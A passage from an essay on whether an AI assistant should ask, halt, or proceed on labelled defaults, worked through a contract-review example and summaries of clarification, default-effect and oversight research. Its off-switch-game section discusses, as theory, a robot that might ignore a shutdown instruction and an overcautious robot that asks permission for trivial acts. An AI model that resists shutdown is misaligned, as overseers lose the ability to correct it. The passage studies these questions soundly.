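The table also gives the value of information. An answer that is certain to be correct saves all the time lost to guessing, so it is worth 4.2 minutes in the first column and 20.4 in the second. Asking takes 5 minutes in both.

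The calculation for asking holds only if somebody replies. If nobody does, the assistant has to choose between proceeding and halting. When h is 300, halting is better than proceeding on a labelled assumption only if the delay loses the company less than 20.4 minutes of work. A delay until the next morning might do almost no harm if the agreement is due next month, but a lot if the supplier is waiting to sign it.

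#### Preferences that recur

The company could instead spend 15 minutes on a set-up interview before the first task and record its positions. When h is 30, labelling takes 12.6 minutes over three similar agreements and 16.8 over four, so the interview saves time if there are four or more.

Asking about the secrecy period once, for 5 minutes, and recording the answer takes 10 minutes less than the interview. It also takes less total time than labelling once there are two or more agreements. The interview becomes worthwhile if it settles more than three questions that the assistant would otherwise ask separately. Both calculations hold only if the answer is a lasting policy rather than a one-off exception.

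#### The chance that somebody notices

The least known of these quantities is q. A company can time how long corrections take and can at least argue about how much a bad clause would cost, but it cannot easily count the errors nobody noticed. A label's effect on q also depends on whether people read the label.

When errors do little harm, the choice between labelling an assumption and leaving it silent is sensitive to q, the chance that people notice a labelled error. With h at 30, a label must raise the chance of noticing an error from 30% to more than 55% to save more time than the minute it takes to read. If it raises the chance only to 50%, labelling loses 5 minutes and the silent assumption is better. With h at 300, raising q to 32% is enough to justify the label, but asking still loses less time than labelling unless people notice about 97% of labelled errors.

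Unlabelled errors may be especially hard to notice when the missing preference is a constraint. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, omitting or blurring constraints reduced the task completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points. Omitting or blurring the goal reduced completion by 57.2 points. A user can usually see that a task is unfinished, but a finished task that breaks an unstated rule looks like a success. The benchmark did not measure how often people would notice such errors, but its results give reason to expect a low q for silent assumptions about limits such as a secrecy period.

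### Estimating the chance that the default is right

Estimating p from how often users correct the assistant's defaults can make it look too high, because users don't notice every error. If 20% of silent defaults are wrong and users notice 30% of those, they correct only 6% of the defaults, and p appears to be 94% instead of 80%. With h at 30, a designer who believed the 94% figure would calculate that silent defaults lose 1.4 minutes and labelled ones 2.0, and might remove the labels. Checking a random sample of finished work with somebody who knows the company's preferences would give a better estimate of p, and would also help to estimate q.

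A new assistant has no such record, so researchers have tried to get estimates from the model itself.

#### Sampling interpretations

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposes a method called IntentSim. The model writes a clarifying question about the request, then answers it ten times as the user, with some randomness. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The more evenly the answers are spread across groups, the higher their entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) and the stronger the case for asking.

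For example, a user asks how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has. The model's clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. In 80% of the simulated answers, the user means awards won. This gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, on a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split. The request is technically ambiguous, but one reading is clearly more likely.

The share of the largest group could serve as a rough estimate of p. If eight of ten simulated purchasing employees say the company's limit is three years, the assistant might put p at 80%. However, the simulation draws on what the model has learned about companies in general, so it could produce ten identical answers because three years is common, even if this company has always insisted on two. The shares also depend on how much randomness the sampling uses, so they are not reliable probabilities.

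Zhang and Choi tested how well IntentSim identifies requests where clarification would improve the model's answer. IntentSim did best in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged from only 0.501 to 0.628, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Its best case was answering questions with GPT-3, where clarifying the 30% of inputs it ranked highest gained 49% of the improvement from clarifying them all. The models tested, GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, are now very old, and newer ones may simulate users better.

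#### Uncertainty about the request and about the action

Low confidence can have different causes. A shopping agent may be unsure because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size, or because it has a precise description and cannot find the matching product. Asking the user helps in the first case but probably not in the second.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), an agent reports two numbers at each step: its confidence that the next action will make progress and its uncertainty about what the user wants. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 when critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

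Matsnev tested this approach on shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the tasks. The score, F1, combines the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked a question with the share of its questions that were about incomplete tasks. On the household tasks, the approach's average F1 across five models was 73% higher than that of agents that reported only one confidence number, and 36% higher than that of agents that also kept a record of their earlier confidence.

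The numbers are still poor estimates of probability. In the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the share of incomplete tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. With all the methods, agents' stated confidence in their actions also exceeded their success rate. The extra reporting may have lowered performance too, since average success across all the tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two numbers. Matsnev attributes this to the agent spending its reasoning on whether the goal is complete instead of on the task.

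A designer could calibrate the agent's uncertainty reports against checked cases. If the default is right in 60% of the cases where the agent reports an uncertainty of 0.3, then p for those cases is 60%, whatever the 0.3 seems to mean.

#### Information gain

Another approach measures how much a question would reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected information gain of a question as

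H(goal | context) − average of H(goal | context, question, answer)

where H is entropy and the average is over the answers the user might give. They use an approximation of it as a training reward.

Information gain helps in choosing between questions about the same decision. For example, asking whether the company accepts more than three years is more informative than asking whether it accepts more than thirty, because almost everyone would answer no to the second question. But information gain does not account for stakes. If the assistant is equally unsure whether the employee prefers comments in the margin and whether the company accepts unlimited liability, a yes-or-no question about either gains one bit. Only the value of information reflects how much worse a mistake about liability would be.

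### Irreversible harm

If the assistant emails the mark-up to the supplier before anybody has read the label, noticing an error no longer reduces the time lost to it. The term in square brackets becomes h, and the expected time lost by acting is (1 − p)h. With p at 80% and h at 300, this is 60 minutes.

p would have to exceed 98.3% for acting to lose less time, on average, than asking a 5-minute question. If the error would lose 10,000 minutes, or about 21 working days, p would have to exceed 99.95%. None of the methods above can distinguish 99% from 99.95%, yet the expected loss is 100 minutes at 99% and 5 minutes at 99.95%. Ten simulated answers cannot even reliably distinguish 90% from 95%.

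When an action is irreversible and could do serious harm, a fixed rule to ask or halt is safer than relying on an estimate of p. The rule only needs to cover the irreversible step, because an employee who notices a wrong default in an unsent draft still loses only 10 minutes.

Expected loss has another weakness, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. A company might reasonably prefer the certain loss, especially if the larger one would put it out of business.

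### Several gaps at once

Small uncertainties add up. If a mark-up relies on five independent defaults, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

Considering each gap separately can also give the wrong answer about whether to ask. With h at 30, each labelled default takes 4.2 minutes and each separate question takes 5, so the assistant would label all five, which takes 21 minutes. But much of the time a question takes is due to the interruption. If the first question takes 5 minutes and each additional one in the same message takes only 1, asking all five takes 9 minutes.

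Labels also affect each other, because an employee who reads one note carefully may skim a list of five. If this reduces q from 70% to 50%, each label loses 5 minutes compared with saying nothing. The assistant may then do better to label only the defaults that would do the most harm if wrong.

Sometimes one answer makes other questions unnecessary. If the company never agrees to the courts of a supplier's home country and this supplier will not accept any others, the secrecy period no longer matters. Questions can also be useful only in combination. Suppose the assistant does not know whether this supplier is the company's only source of a component, or whether the company makes exceptions for such suppliers. The two answers together would change the mark-up, even though either alone might not. The method of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, so it could give both questions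 a value of zero, and the assistant would ask neither.

### Choosing without probabilities

A designer who has no credible estimate of p can use the minimax regret rule. The regret of a response is how much worse it turns out than the response that would have been best in hindsight. The designer works out each response's largest possible regret and chooses the response for which this is smallest.

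Suppose that the designer accepts the earlier figures for q, with h at 30, but knows nothing about p:

| Response | Cost if default is right | Cost if default is wrong | Regret if right | Regret if wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0 | 24 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Labelled assumption | 1 | 17 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Question | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under this rule, the assistant should ask even when p is 80%, although labelling the assumption would then take less time on average. If a wrong guess about margin comments wastes only 2 minutes, the assistant should make a silent assumption instead, because that is best in both cases and so has zero regret. But the rule ignores how likely a default is to be right, so an assistant that followed it strictly would ask too often, including when the default is almost certainly right.

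Usually the designer knows something about p. If it is between 60% and 90%, the largest regret is 4.6 minutes for silence, 2.4 for labelling and 2.6 for asking, so labelling is narrowly the best choice. When h is 300, asking loses the least time throughout this range, so the exact value of p does not matter. Trying a range of values is therefore a good first step, and better estimates are worth the effort only if the recommendation changes within the range.

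Tsvilodub and colleagues model people's questions using expected regret. Unlike minimax regret, it weights each possible loss by its probability, so an unlikely loss counts for less.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known theoretical argument for deferring to a person. In the game, a robot can take an action that has some value U to a human. The robot's objective is to maximise that value, but it is uncertain what the value is. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

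If the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her, proposing gives the robot the better of U and zero in every case, so on average it never does worse than acting or switching off. Proposing is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident about which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

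Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking immediately has an expected value of 40. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 90% chance that Alice approves, in which case the average value is 45. Otherwise the value is zero. Proposing therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

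So deferring is better, but only by 0.5, which is the value of information here. The game assumes that answering a question takes none of Alice's time or patience. If answering would take more than 0.5 worth of them, Rob should book without asking. Freedman and Gleave make this objection in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* with the example of a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before picking up a mug or touching a cushion.

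The argument also depends on Alice answering correctly. Neth supposes that, with a small probability ε, Alice rejects a hotel she would like or approves one she would dislike. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The contract assistant gains more from an answer, so it can tolerate more errors. Suppose h is 300, the employee sometimes misstates the company's policy, and people notice that mistake as rarely as they notice a silent assumption. Asking would then remain better than labelling until about 7% of answers were wrong.

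Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning human favour deferring. A robot with a strong opinion and a human who often overrules it for no good reason favour acting. Their example of a case where deferring would be wrong is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

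An overconfident robot may therefore ignore a human who is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the related problem that an AI system's code may contain errors, so its uncertainty about what people want could also be wrong. Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. The robot needs an accurate estimate, and an assistant that misjudges p has the same problem.

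Human knowledge matters as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

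| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve only when their system runs version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 immediately, because a mismatch does little harm, and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, which could crash the older system.

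But if the assistant can tell the user which version the code suits, she can approve exactly the right cases and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. This is a good reason to put the relevant facts into a question. Asking "Is the secrecy clause acceptable?" does little to help an employee who has not noticed that the clause lasts five years. Garber and colleagues also find that limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential, so a vague question is not always an improvement.

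Finally, the original game has only one round. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot that could try something else later would lose that opportunity by switching off, so it might ignore an instruction to do so. They largely fix this by letting the human say "wait", which rejects the proposed action without ending the robot's work. An assistant that halts should also let users refuse in more than one way, because an employee who rejects a three-year limit probably still wants the rest of the mark-up.

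## Proceeding: choosing a default and labelling it

An assistant that proceeds must choose a default for the missing preference and label it so that someone can correct it. The choice matters even when the label is good, because people often keep the defaults they receive.

### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

Courts face a similar problem when two businesses sign a contract that leaves something out and later disagree about it. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) explains that courts often use a majoritarian default, the term that most parties in that position would have wanted. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods omits the price, American courts will usually fill in a reasonable one, so parties who are happy with that don't need to write it down.

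A penalty default is a term that the parties would not want, chosen to make them state what they do want. For example, courts generally refuse to enforce a sales contract that omits the quantity, as though the parties had agreed to sell nothing. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can reconstruct one later. Penalty defaults can also bring out information that one side would otherwise withhold. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court did not award the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect the loss. Under that rule, customers who would lose a lot from a delay have a reason to warn the carrier.

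The majoritarian default also works fairly well for AI assistants. If most companies like the equipment maker accept up to three years of secrecy, the assistant assumes three years, and most users have nothing to correct. But the approach works best for preferences that vary little. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, observe that courts have developed only a small set of default rules, which they can apply almost regardless of context. One rule sets damages using only the contract price and the market price. A rule that many parties accept has to suit very different businesses, and a developer that ships one assistant to thousands of companies has the same difficulty.

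Anthropic has published skills with and without default criteria. A skill is a file of written instructions that the model loads for one kind of task. The *triage-nda* skill sorts incoming confidentiality agreements (NDAs) using standard screening criteria. *NDA Review* does a similar job but contains no default positions on NDA terms, because the law, the market and each team's tolerance of risk "vary too much for hardcoded defaults to be safe". A company can use standard criteria immediately, but it then relies on somebody else's idea of a normal agreement.

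The penalty default works less well for an assistant. In the contract case, the assistant might change the secrecy period to one month and expect the employee to object. Businesses and their lawyers know before they sign that a court will treat a missing quantity as zero. The employee doesn't know that the assistant fills gaps with absurd values, so nothing prompts the employee to state the period in advance. If the employee also fails to object, the supplier receives an absurd proposal, whereas nobody ships the wrong goods when a court treats a quantity as zero.

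A penalty also works only if the person penalised has the missing information. The mill's owners knew what a delay would do to them, but the purchasing employee isn't withholding anything and may have to ask the finance director. An assistant can also usually ask for the information, whereas a court cannot question the parties before they sign.

Leaving a blank keeps most of the benefit of a penalty default with less danger. The clause reads "__ years", and the software will not send the document until somebody fills it in. This amounts to halting on a single clause, and it resembles the "active decisions" that some employers require of staff instead of setting a default for them.

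### Using the company's history

An assistant, unlike a court applying a general rule, can often look up what its principal has done before. Anthropic builds its legal plugins, which are bundles of skills, around an interview that asks for documents such as a signed agreement, a playbook of the team's positions or an earlier review. Its *Product Counsel Plugin* has Claude read ten past product launch reviews to learn what the user's company blocks and what it allows.

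An assistant inferring a preference from documents should distinguish a company's usual terms from its limits. Suppose thirty of the equipment maker's forty signed agreements last two years and ten last three. Two years is the most common period, but the company has repeatedly accepted three, so three is the better estimate of the longest period it will accept.

Documents may also contradict what people at the company believe. Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Product Practice Setup*, an independent adaptation of Anthropic's skills, gives the example of a user who says the company bans comparative advertising claims, although a past review approved one. The model has to point out the mismatch and ask which to follow. If it silently followed the documents, it could turn an old mistake into a policy.

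### Cautious and reversible defaults

The value that is most likely to be right is not always the best default, because mistakes in one direction can be much worse. Suppose that the assistant has no company history, and that among similar companies 20% accept at most two years of secrecy, 50% at most three and 30% at most five. If the assistant's default is longer than the company accepts, the company loses 300 minutes renegotiating. If it is shorter, the company loses 30 minutes in unnecessary haggling. Ignoring the chance that somebody corrects the draft first, the expected losses are:

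| Default | Chance that it is wrong | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 80% | 24 |
| Three years | 50% | 69 |
| Five years | 70% | 210 |

Two years is the best default here, even though it is wrong for four in five companies. Three years is better only if the haggling takes more than 120 minutes.

The assistant can't tell which default is cautious until it knows which loss to avoid. If this supplier is the only source of a component, the worst outcome may be losing the supplier, in which case the cautious choice is to accept five years. If the equipment maker were disclosing secrets instead of receiving them, a longer period would protect it better. *NDA Review* therefore requires Claude to establish which side the company is on before applying any positions.

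Being cautious about who reviews the work is often easier than being cautious about what it contains. Anthropic's skill classifies agreements as green (ready to sign), yellow (a lawyer should look at particular points) or red (stop and talk to the legal team). If the company has no lawyer-reviewed positions, Claude must not choose green. Yellow is a sensible default because it sends the agreement to someone who can decide. Anthropic's *Vendor Agreement Review* includes a similar option for a contract with no stated price. When the price determines which manager must approve the contract, the user can have Claude send it to the more senior one.

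If the assistant cannot tell which mistake would be worse, it can choose the value that is easiest to change later. OpenAI's preference for archiving emails over deleting them follows this logic. In a negotiation, a company can more easily go from two years up to three than from five back down to three. Before anything goes to the supplier, the format of the edits affects how easily they can be changed more than the value does. Anthropic designed its contract skills to produce tracked changes in Microsoft Word, so a reviewer can reject one edit and keep the others.

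A default that is easy to reverse can still do harm, though. Making no change is often the easiest choice to reverse, for example leaving the five years in place and adding a comment. But if the employee overlooks the comment and the company signs, the company is bound for five years. A designer should therefore consider both how easily someone could change the default and what happens if nobody revisits it.

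For the secrecy period, I would put the company's own history first where it shows a clear pattern.

Without such a pattern, two years is the better default if overcommitting would be costly, and three years if the main risk is needless haggling. For the tone of the margin comments, the majority's preference is good enough.

### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared people who would get an option unless they opted out with people who would get it only if they opted in. Making the option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake was on average about 27 percentage points higher when the option was the default.

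Results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation reflected differences between the studies, not chance, so a designer should not expect a 27-point effect in any particular product. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the factors in the meta-analysis explained little of this variation, and investigates another factor, how long people have to decide. Default effects were small or absent when people had more time. An employee who skims a mark-up between meetings is probably more like the people who had less time.

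These were mostly choices such as whether to donate organs or join a savings plan, where people could see the option. A default inside a long mark-up is less visible, so people might keep it more often, though they might also read a contract more carefully than a donor form. Jachimowicz and colleagues also excluded comparisons with forced choices, so their result does not show how people would have chosen if asked, which is what a designer deciding between a default and a question would most like to know.

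One finding is that defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Three years in a legal assistant's mark-up looks like legal advice, so if the assistant chose it only because it is a common figure, the label should make that clear. An employee who leaves the three years unchanged may have noticed the default and deferred to it, so an uncorrected default is weak evidence that the company agrees.

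### Who bears the errors

A majoritarian default is most often wrong for people with unusual needs. If three years suits nine companies in ten, the overall error rate is only 10%, but the tenth company gets the wrong draft every time until somebody corrects the default. Assuming a country is especially troublesome because a wrong guess can affect answers about tax, employment, courts and much else.

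*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Each prompt named no country and came in English and Chinese versions. An annotator recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers used.

With no added instructions, the four American models assumed the United States in 29% of their answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When prompted in Chinese, the same models assumed China in 43% of their answers and the United States in less than 1%. When all seven models were told to give only their single best answer, they assumed the United States in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and China in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts.

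Under the single-answer instruction, the three Chinese models assumed the United States in 81% of their answers to English prompts, so the models were not simply assuming their developers' home country. They seem to have used language as a clue to location, which is a poor clue when the user is a Chinese speaker in Canada or a German company that works in English.

The 74.5% figure overstates how often models assume the United States in ordinary use, because the prompts were bare phrases and the instruction ruled out comparisons. Real users often give clues, such as a currency or the name of an agency. But a business could easily give its assistant such an instruction to keep answers short. The demand for a single answer seems to have turned visible uncertainty into a default, since telling the models to answer "directly and concisely" did not have that effect.

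Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location or stating the assumed scope at the beginning of the answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how well models answer information-seeking questions, includes a similar criterion. If a question gives no clue to the country, an answer that relies on American agencies, laws or dollar amounts fails this criterion unless it prominently acknowledges that the information is specific to the United States or prompts the user to check local rules.

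That is a reasonable minimum, but a reader in Canada who learns that an answer covers only American law still has no answer. A label lets users see that the default is wrong for them, but they still have to do the extra work. *Vendor Agreement Review* has the same limitation. If the company has not completed the set-up interview, the user can type "provisional" and get a review that assumes American law, a moderate appetite for risk and that the user is a lawyer. A British company would get a review that was clearly labelled but applied the wrong country's law.

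Ayres and Gertner recognised that the majority's preference is not necessarily the best default, because it also matters how easily each party can opt out of a rule that does not suit them. Asking once at set-up which country applies takes each user a few seconds and spares the minority a long series of corrections. The assistant can often check the company's address instead of asking.

### What a useful label contains

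A vague label tells the reader only that something, somewhere, might be wrong:

> This draft relies on certain assumptions. Please review it carefully.

The employee would have to reread the whole agreement to find the assumptions, and might still miss the secrecy period. A specific label does that work in advance:

> I changed the secrecy period in clause 4 from five years to three. The company has no recorded limit, and three years is a common figure, not a recommendation. If the company accepts five years, you can undo this by rejecting the change in clause 4 and deleting the second sentence of the draft email to the supplier, which also mentions it. The finance director can confirm the limit.

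This label gives the assumption, how to change it, everything that depends on it, and the alternative. It also identifies someone who can decide when the reader can't.

Decisions that depend on an assumption are easy to forget when labelling it. For the contract with no stated price, Anthropic tells Claude not to silently assume a value and then use it to choose the approver, because "the assumption propagates into the approval call". Instead, the user can tell Claude whether the price is above or below the approval threshold, and the memo then records that the choice of approver relied on this. Labelling only the price would not warn anybody that the wrong manager might be approving the contract.

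In provisional mode, Claude puts the tag [PROVISIONAL] on the note to the reviewer and on every finding. The tag is honest and hard to miss, but it shows only that the company has no playbook, not which findings a playbook would change. Unlimited liability, which almost any company would resist, gets the same tag as a term that many companies accept. *NDA Review* has a more specific alternative. When Claude flags a term that the company's positions do not cover, it can write "playbook is silent on this" next to the term as the reason.

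### Summaries, marks in the text and editable fields

A summary at the top reaches readers who never get to clause 4, and it shows them all the important assumptions together. It suits assumptions that affect the whole document, such as the country or which side the company is on. In one of Anthropic's contract-review skills, if the user has turned off confirmations, Claude chooses how to handle each document without asking and logs the choice, which the user would otherwise not see, at the top of the memo. However, because a summary is separate from the text it affects, an employee who goes straight to clause 4 will miss it.

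A mark in the text is next to the words it qualifies, so the reader sees it while reading them. But marks interrupt the reading, and when there are twenty, the reader can miss the two that matter. Marks also help little with an assumption that affects several places, unless each place has its own mark.

An editable field lets the reader change the assumption. When the employee changes "three" to "five" in a box, the software updates both the clause and the email, so nobody can fix one and forget the other. This form is the easiest to correct, but it needs an interface that can track the dependencies, and the field may become ordinary text when somebody exports the document. A tracked change is simpler and works in a normal word processor. The employee can reject it with one click, but this doesn't update the email.

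These forms work well together. In the contract case, the assistant could list the secrecy period and the liability cap at the top, link each to a comment on the relevant clause, and make both values editable. Finding out whether readers act on any of this would require separate evidence.

### Missing preferences and unverified facts

Missing preferences and unverified facts need different remedies, so they should have different marks. Suppose the mark-up puts [VERIFY] beside the three-year limit. A careful lawyer might find from a survey of commercial agreements that three years is common and remove the mark, even though the company has still not decided what limit it accepts.

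Anthropic's markers mostly concern facts and sources. Anthropic's *Draft* (2026), a skill for students in law school clinics, has Claude place [FACT NEEDED], [VERIFY] and [UNCERTAIN] in a first draft, with the instruction "flag missing, never guess". This is a good rule for facts, since a made-up date in an eviction defence is false, but an assumed secrecy period can be a reasonable proposal. Anthropic's *Legal Clinic* describes every such marker as a prompt to verify, which would not help with a preference.

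*Product Practice Setup* has separate marks for preferences. The table shows how these marks and Anthropic's differ in what a reader needs to do.

| Mark | What is missing | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| [FACT NEEDED] | A fact that the draft requires | Get it from the client or the file |
| [VERIFY] | Confirmation of a statement | Check a reliable source |
| [PROVISIONAL] | The company's positions in general | Complete the set-up interview |
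| [DEFAULT - tune later] | A preference, with a default in use | Confirm or replace the default |
| [PENDING] | An answer to a set-up question | Answer it |

The last two marks are worth keeping separate because a default is already affecting the work, while a pending field may not be. Even these marks need a few more words, since a reader who sees only "Tune later" doesn't know what the alternative is or which parts of the work would change.

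Facts can also need more than one kind of label. For example, a vendor agreement may refer to a separate data-protection agreement by web address. Anthropic requires different labels for an agreement that does not exist and one that Claude has not read. The company would have to negotiate a missing agreement, whereas somebody only has to open an unread one.

### How labels get lost

An assumption can lose its label without anybody deciding that it is correct. The employee may copy clause 4 into an email without the note at the top. In Word, accepting all the tracked changes makes "three years" look the same as the supplier's own wording.

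Summaries can also lose the provisional tag. *Vendor Agreement Review* includes a template for a two-line Slack message that gives the number of serious issues, a link to the full review and the name of the approver, but has no place for the tag. Claude may add it anyway, because provisional mode generally requires a tag on every output. Without the tag, a colleague who reads only the message would think the issue count was based on company policy.

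A label is more likely to be lost the more agents the work passes through. If each of five successive agents has a 90% chance of preserving the label, it reaches the end only 59% of the time. The default value it marks is much more likely to survive, because later agents need that value to do their work.

Anthropic addresses part of this by instructing Claude to tag each legal citation with its source, such as a research database, a web search or Claude's own memory, and to "never strip or collapse the tags". But the instruction works only if Claude follows it, and it has no effect on another company's agent or on an employee who copies and pastes the text.

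A label is more likely to survive copying if it is in the same sentence as the value, as in "three years (assumed, no company policy)", than if it is in a note on another page. For work that passes between agents, a designer can store each assumption as a record with an identifier, the value, its status and a list of everything that depends on it. Any result that an agent calculates from an assumed value should also count as provisional. Ordinary software can compare the identifiers before and after each step and reject a summary that drops one. A short summary need not repeat every label, but it could include the most consequential assumption and the number of others still unconfirmed.

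Some labels have to be removed before outsiders see the document. The specific label above would tell the supplier that the company might accept five years, which would ruin the company's negotiating position. Anthropic has Claude check where an output is going and offer a cleaned version if it might reach people not covered by legal confidentiality. The same check could require somebody to confirm each important assumption before the software creates the clean copy, since removing the label from an unconfirmed assumption would leave a guess in the document without a warning.

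The most lasting loss occurs when an assistant saves a default in the company's profile without its label. In later reviews, the assistant finds a three-year limit on record and reports it as company policy, without a label because nothing appears to be missing. Agnostic Skills for Legal warns that a wrong fact in a profile spreads to every later output, and has the model list all pending items at the top of the profile. Saved defaults need to be listed there too until somebody with authority confirms them. Anthropic refuses to approve NDAs on default positions because otherwise "a non-lawyer set the positions the next non-lawyer relies on", and the same reason applies here.

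## How users respond to labelled provisional output

A label is worth adding only if it changes what the reader does. In the contract case, the employee should notice that the assistant guessed three years, correct the figure if it is wrong, still trust the parts of the mark-up that do not depend on it, and keep using the assistant.

A direct test of labelling would give two groups the same draft, with the same wrong guess about a preference, and label the guess for only one group. The nearest published experiments all differ from this design. In the closest one, the screen shows a list of the agent's assumptions along with several other aids. Less similar experiments test systems that let people edit assumptions or answer questions about them, and a larger, still less similar body of work studies marking facts that may be false. These experiments suggest that labels help people notice few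 additional errors, and may make them more confident about the errors they miss.

### What people notice without a label

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

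These participants could look up each requirement in a written brief. Somebody reviewing work that rests on a missing preference has no such brief, and must first realise that there was a choice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study in which 12 employees at a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent raised it and one because they happened to be watching. Prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation.

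Records of real use can't show how often users miss wrong assumptions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that 91% of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. But they identified problems by looking for developers' objections, so unnoticed wrong assumptions would not appear in their data. Users may also not check carefully. In a study of a spreadsheet assistant, *TableTalk* (2025), participants did little testing, and evaluators later found formula errors in their work.

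### Lists of an agent's assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three summaries of what Magentic-UI had done: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants used all three to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They caught 65% of wrong answers with the list, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart. However, each format came with different questions, so those for the list may have been easier. The list also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

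The researchers then built the list into a fuller interface and ran a better-controlled experiment with 12 new participants. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the agent's ordinary record of its actions for four answers and the new interface for the other four. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant step and screenshot.

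Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. This is a very small effect (Hedges' g = 0.18, where 0.2 counts as small), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a large gain. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The improvement in accuracy apparently came entirely from participants accepting more correct answers. The published averages imply that they accepted 22 of 24 correct answers with the ordinary record and all 24 with the new interface, but caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the ordinary record (g = 0.85).

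I don't think this is strong evidence against labelling missing preferences. The researchers wrote the lists from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. A label that marks a choice as a guess doesn't reassure users in that way. The questions also had fixed right answers, which left little room for participants' own preferences. Even so, three of the twelve participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and said they would have changed them for their own use. Several expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than in the study.

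### Editing assumptions and answering questions about them

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) comes closer to testing what happens after a reader sees an assumption. In the study, 18 experienced Python users analysed data with three assistants, all of which stated their assumptions. The baseline assistant gave them as a fixed list, while the other two let participants edit them, either all together or one step at a time.

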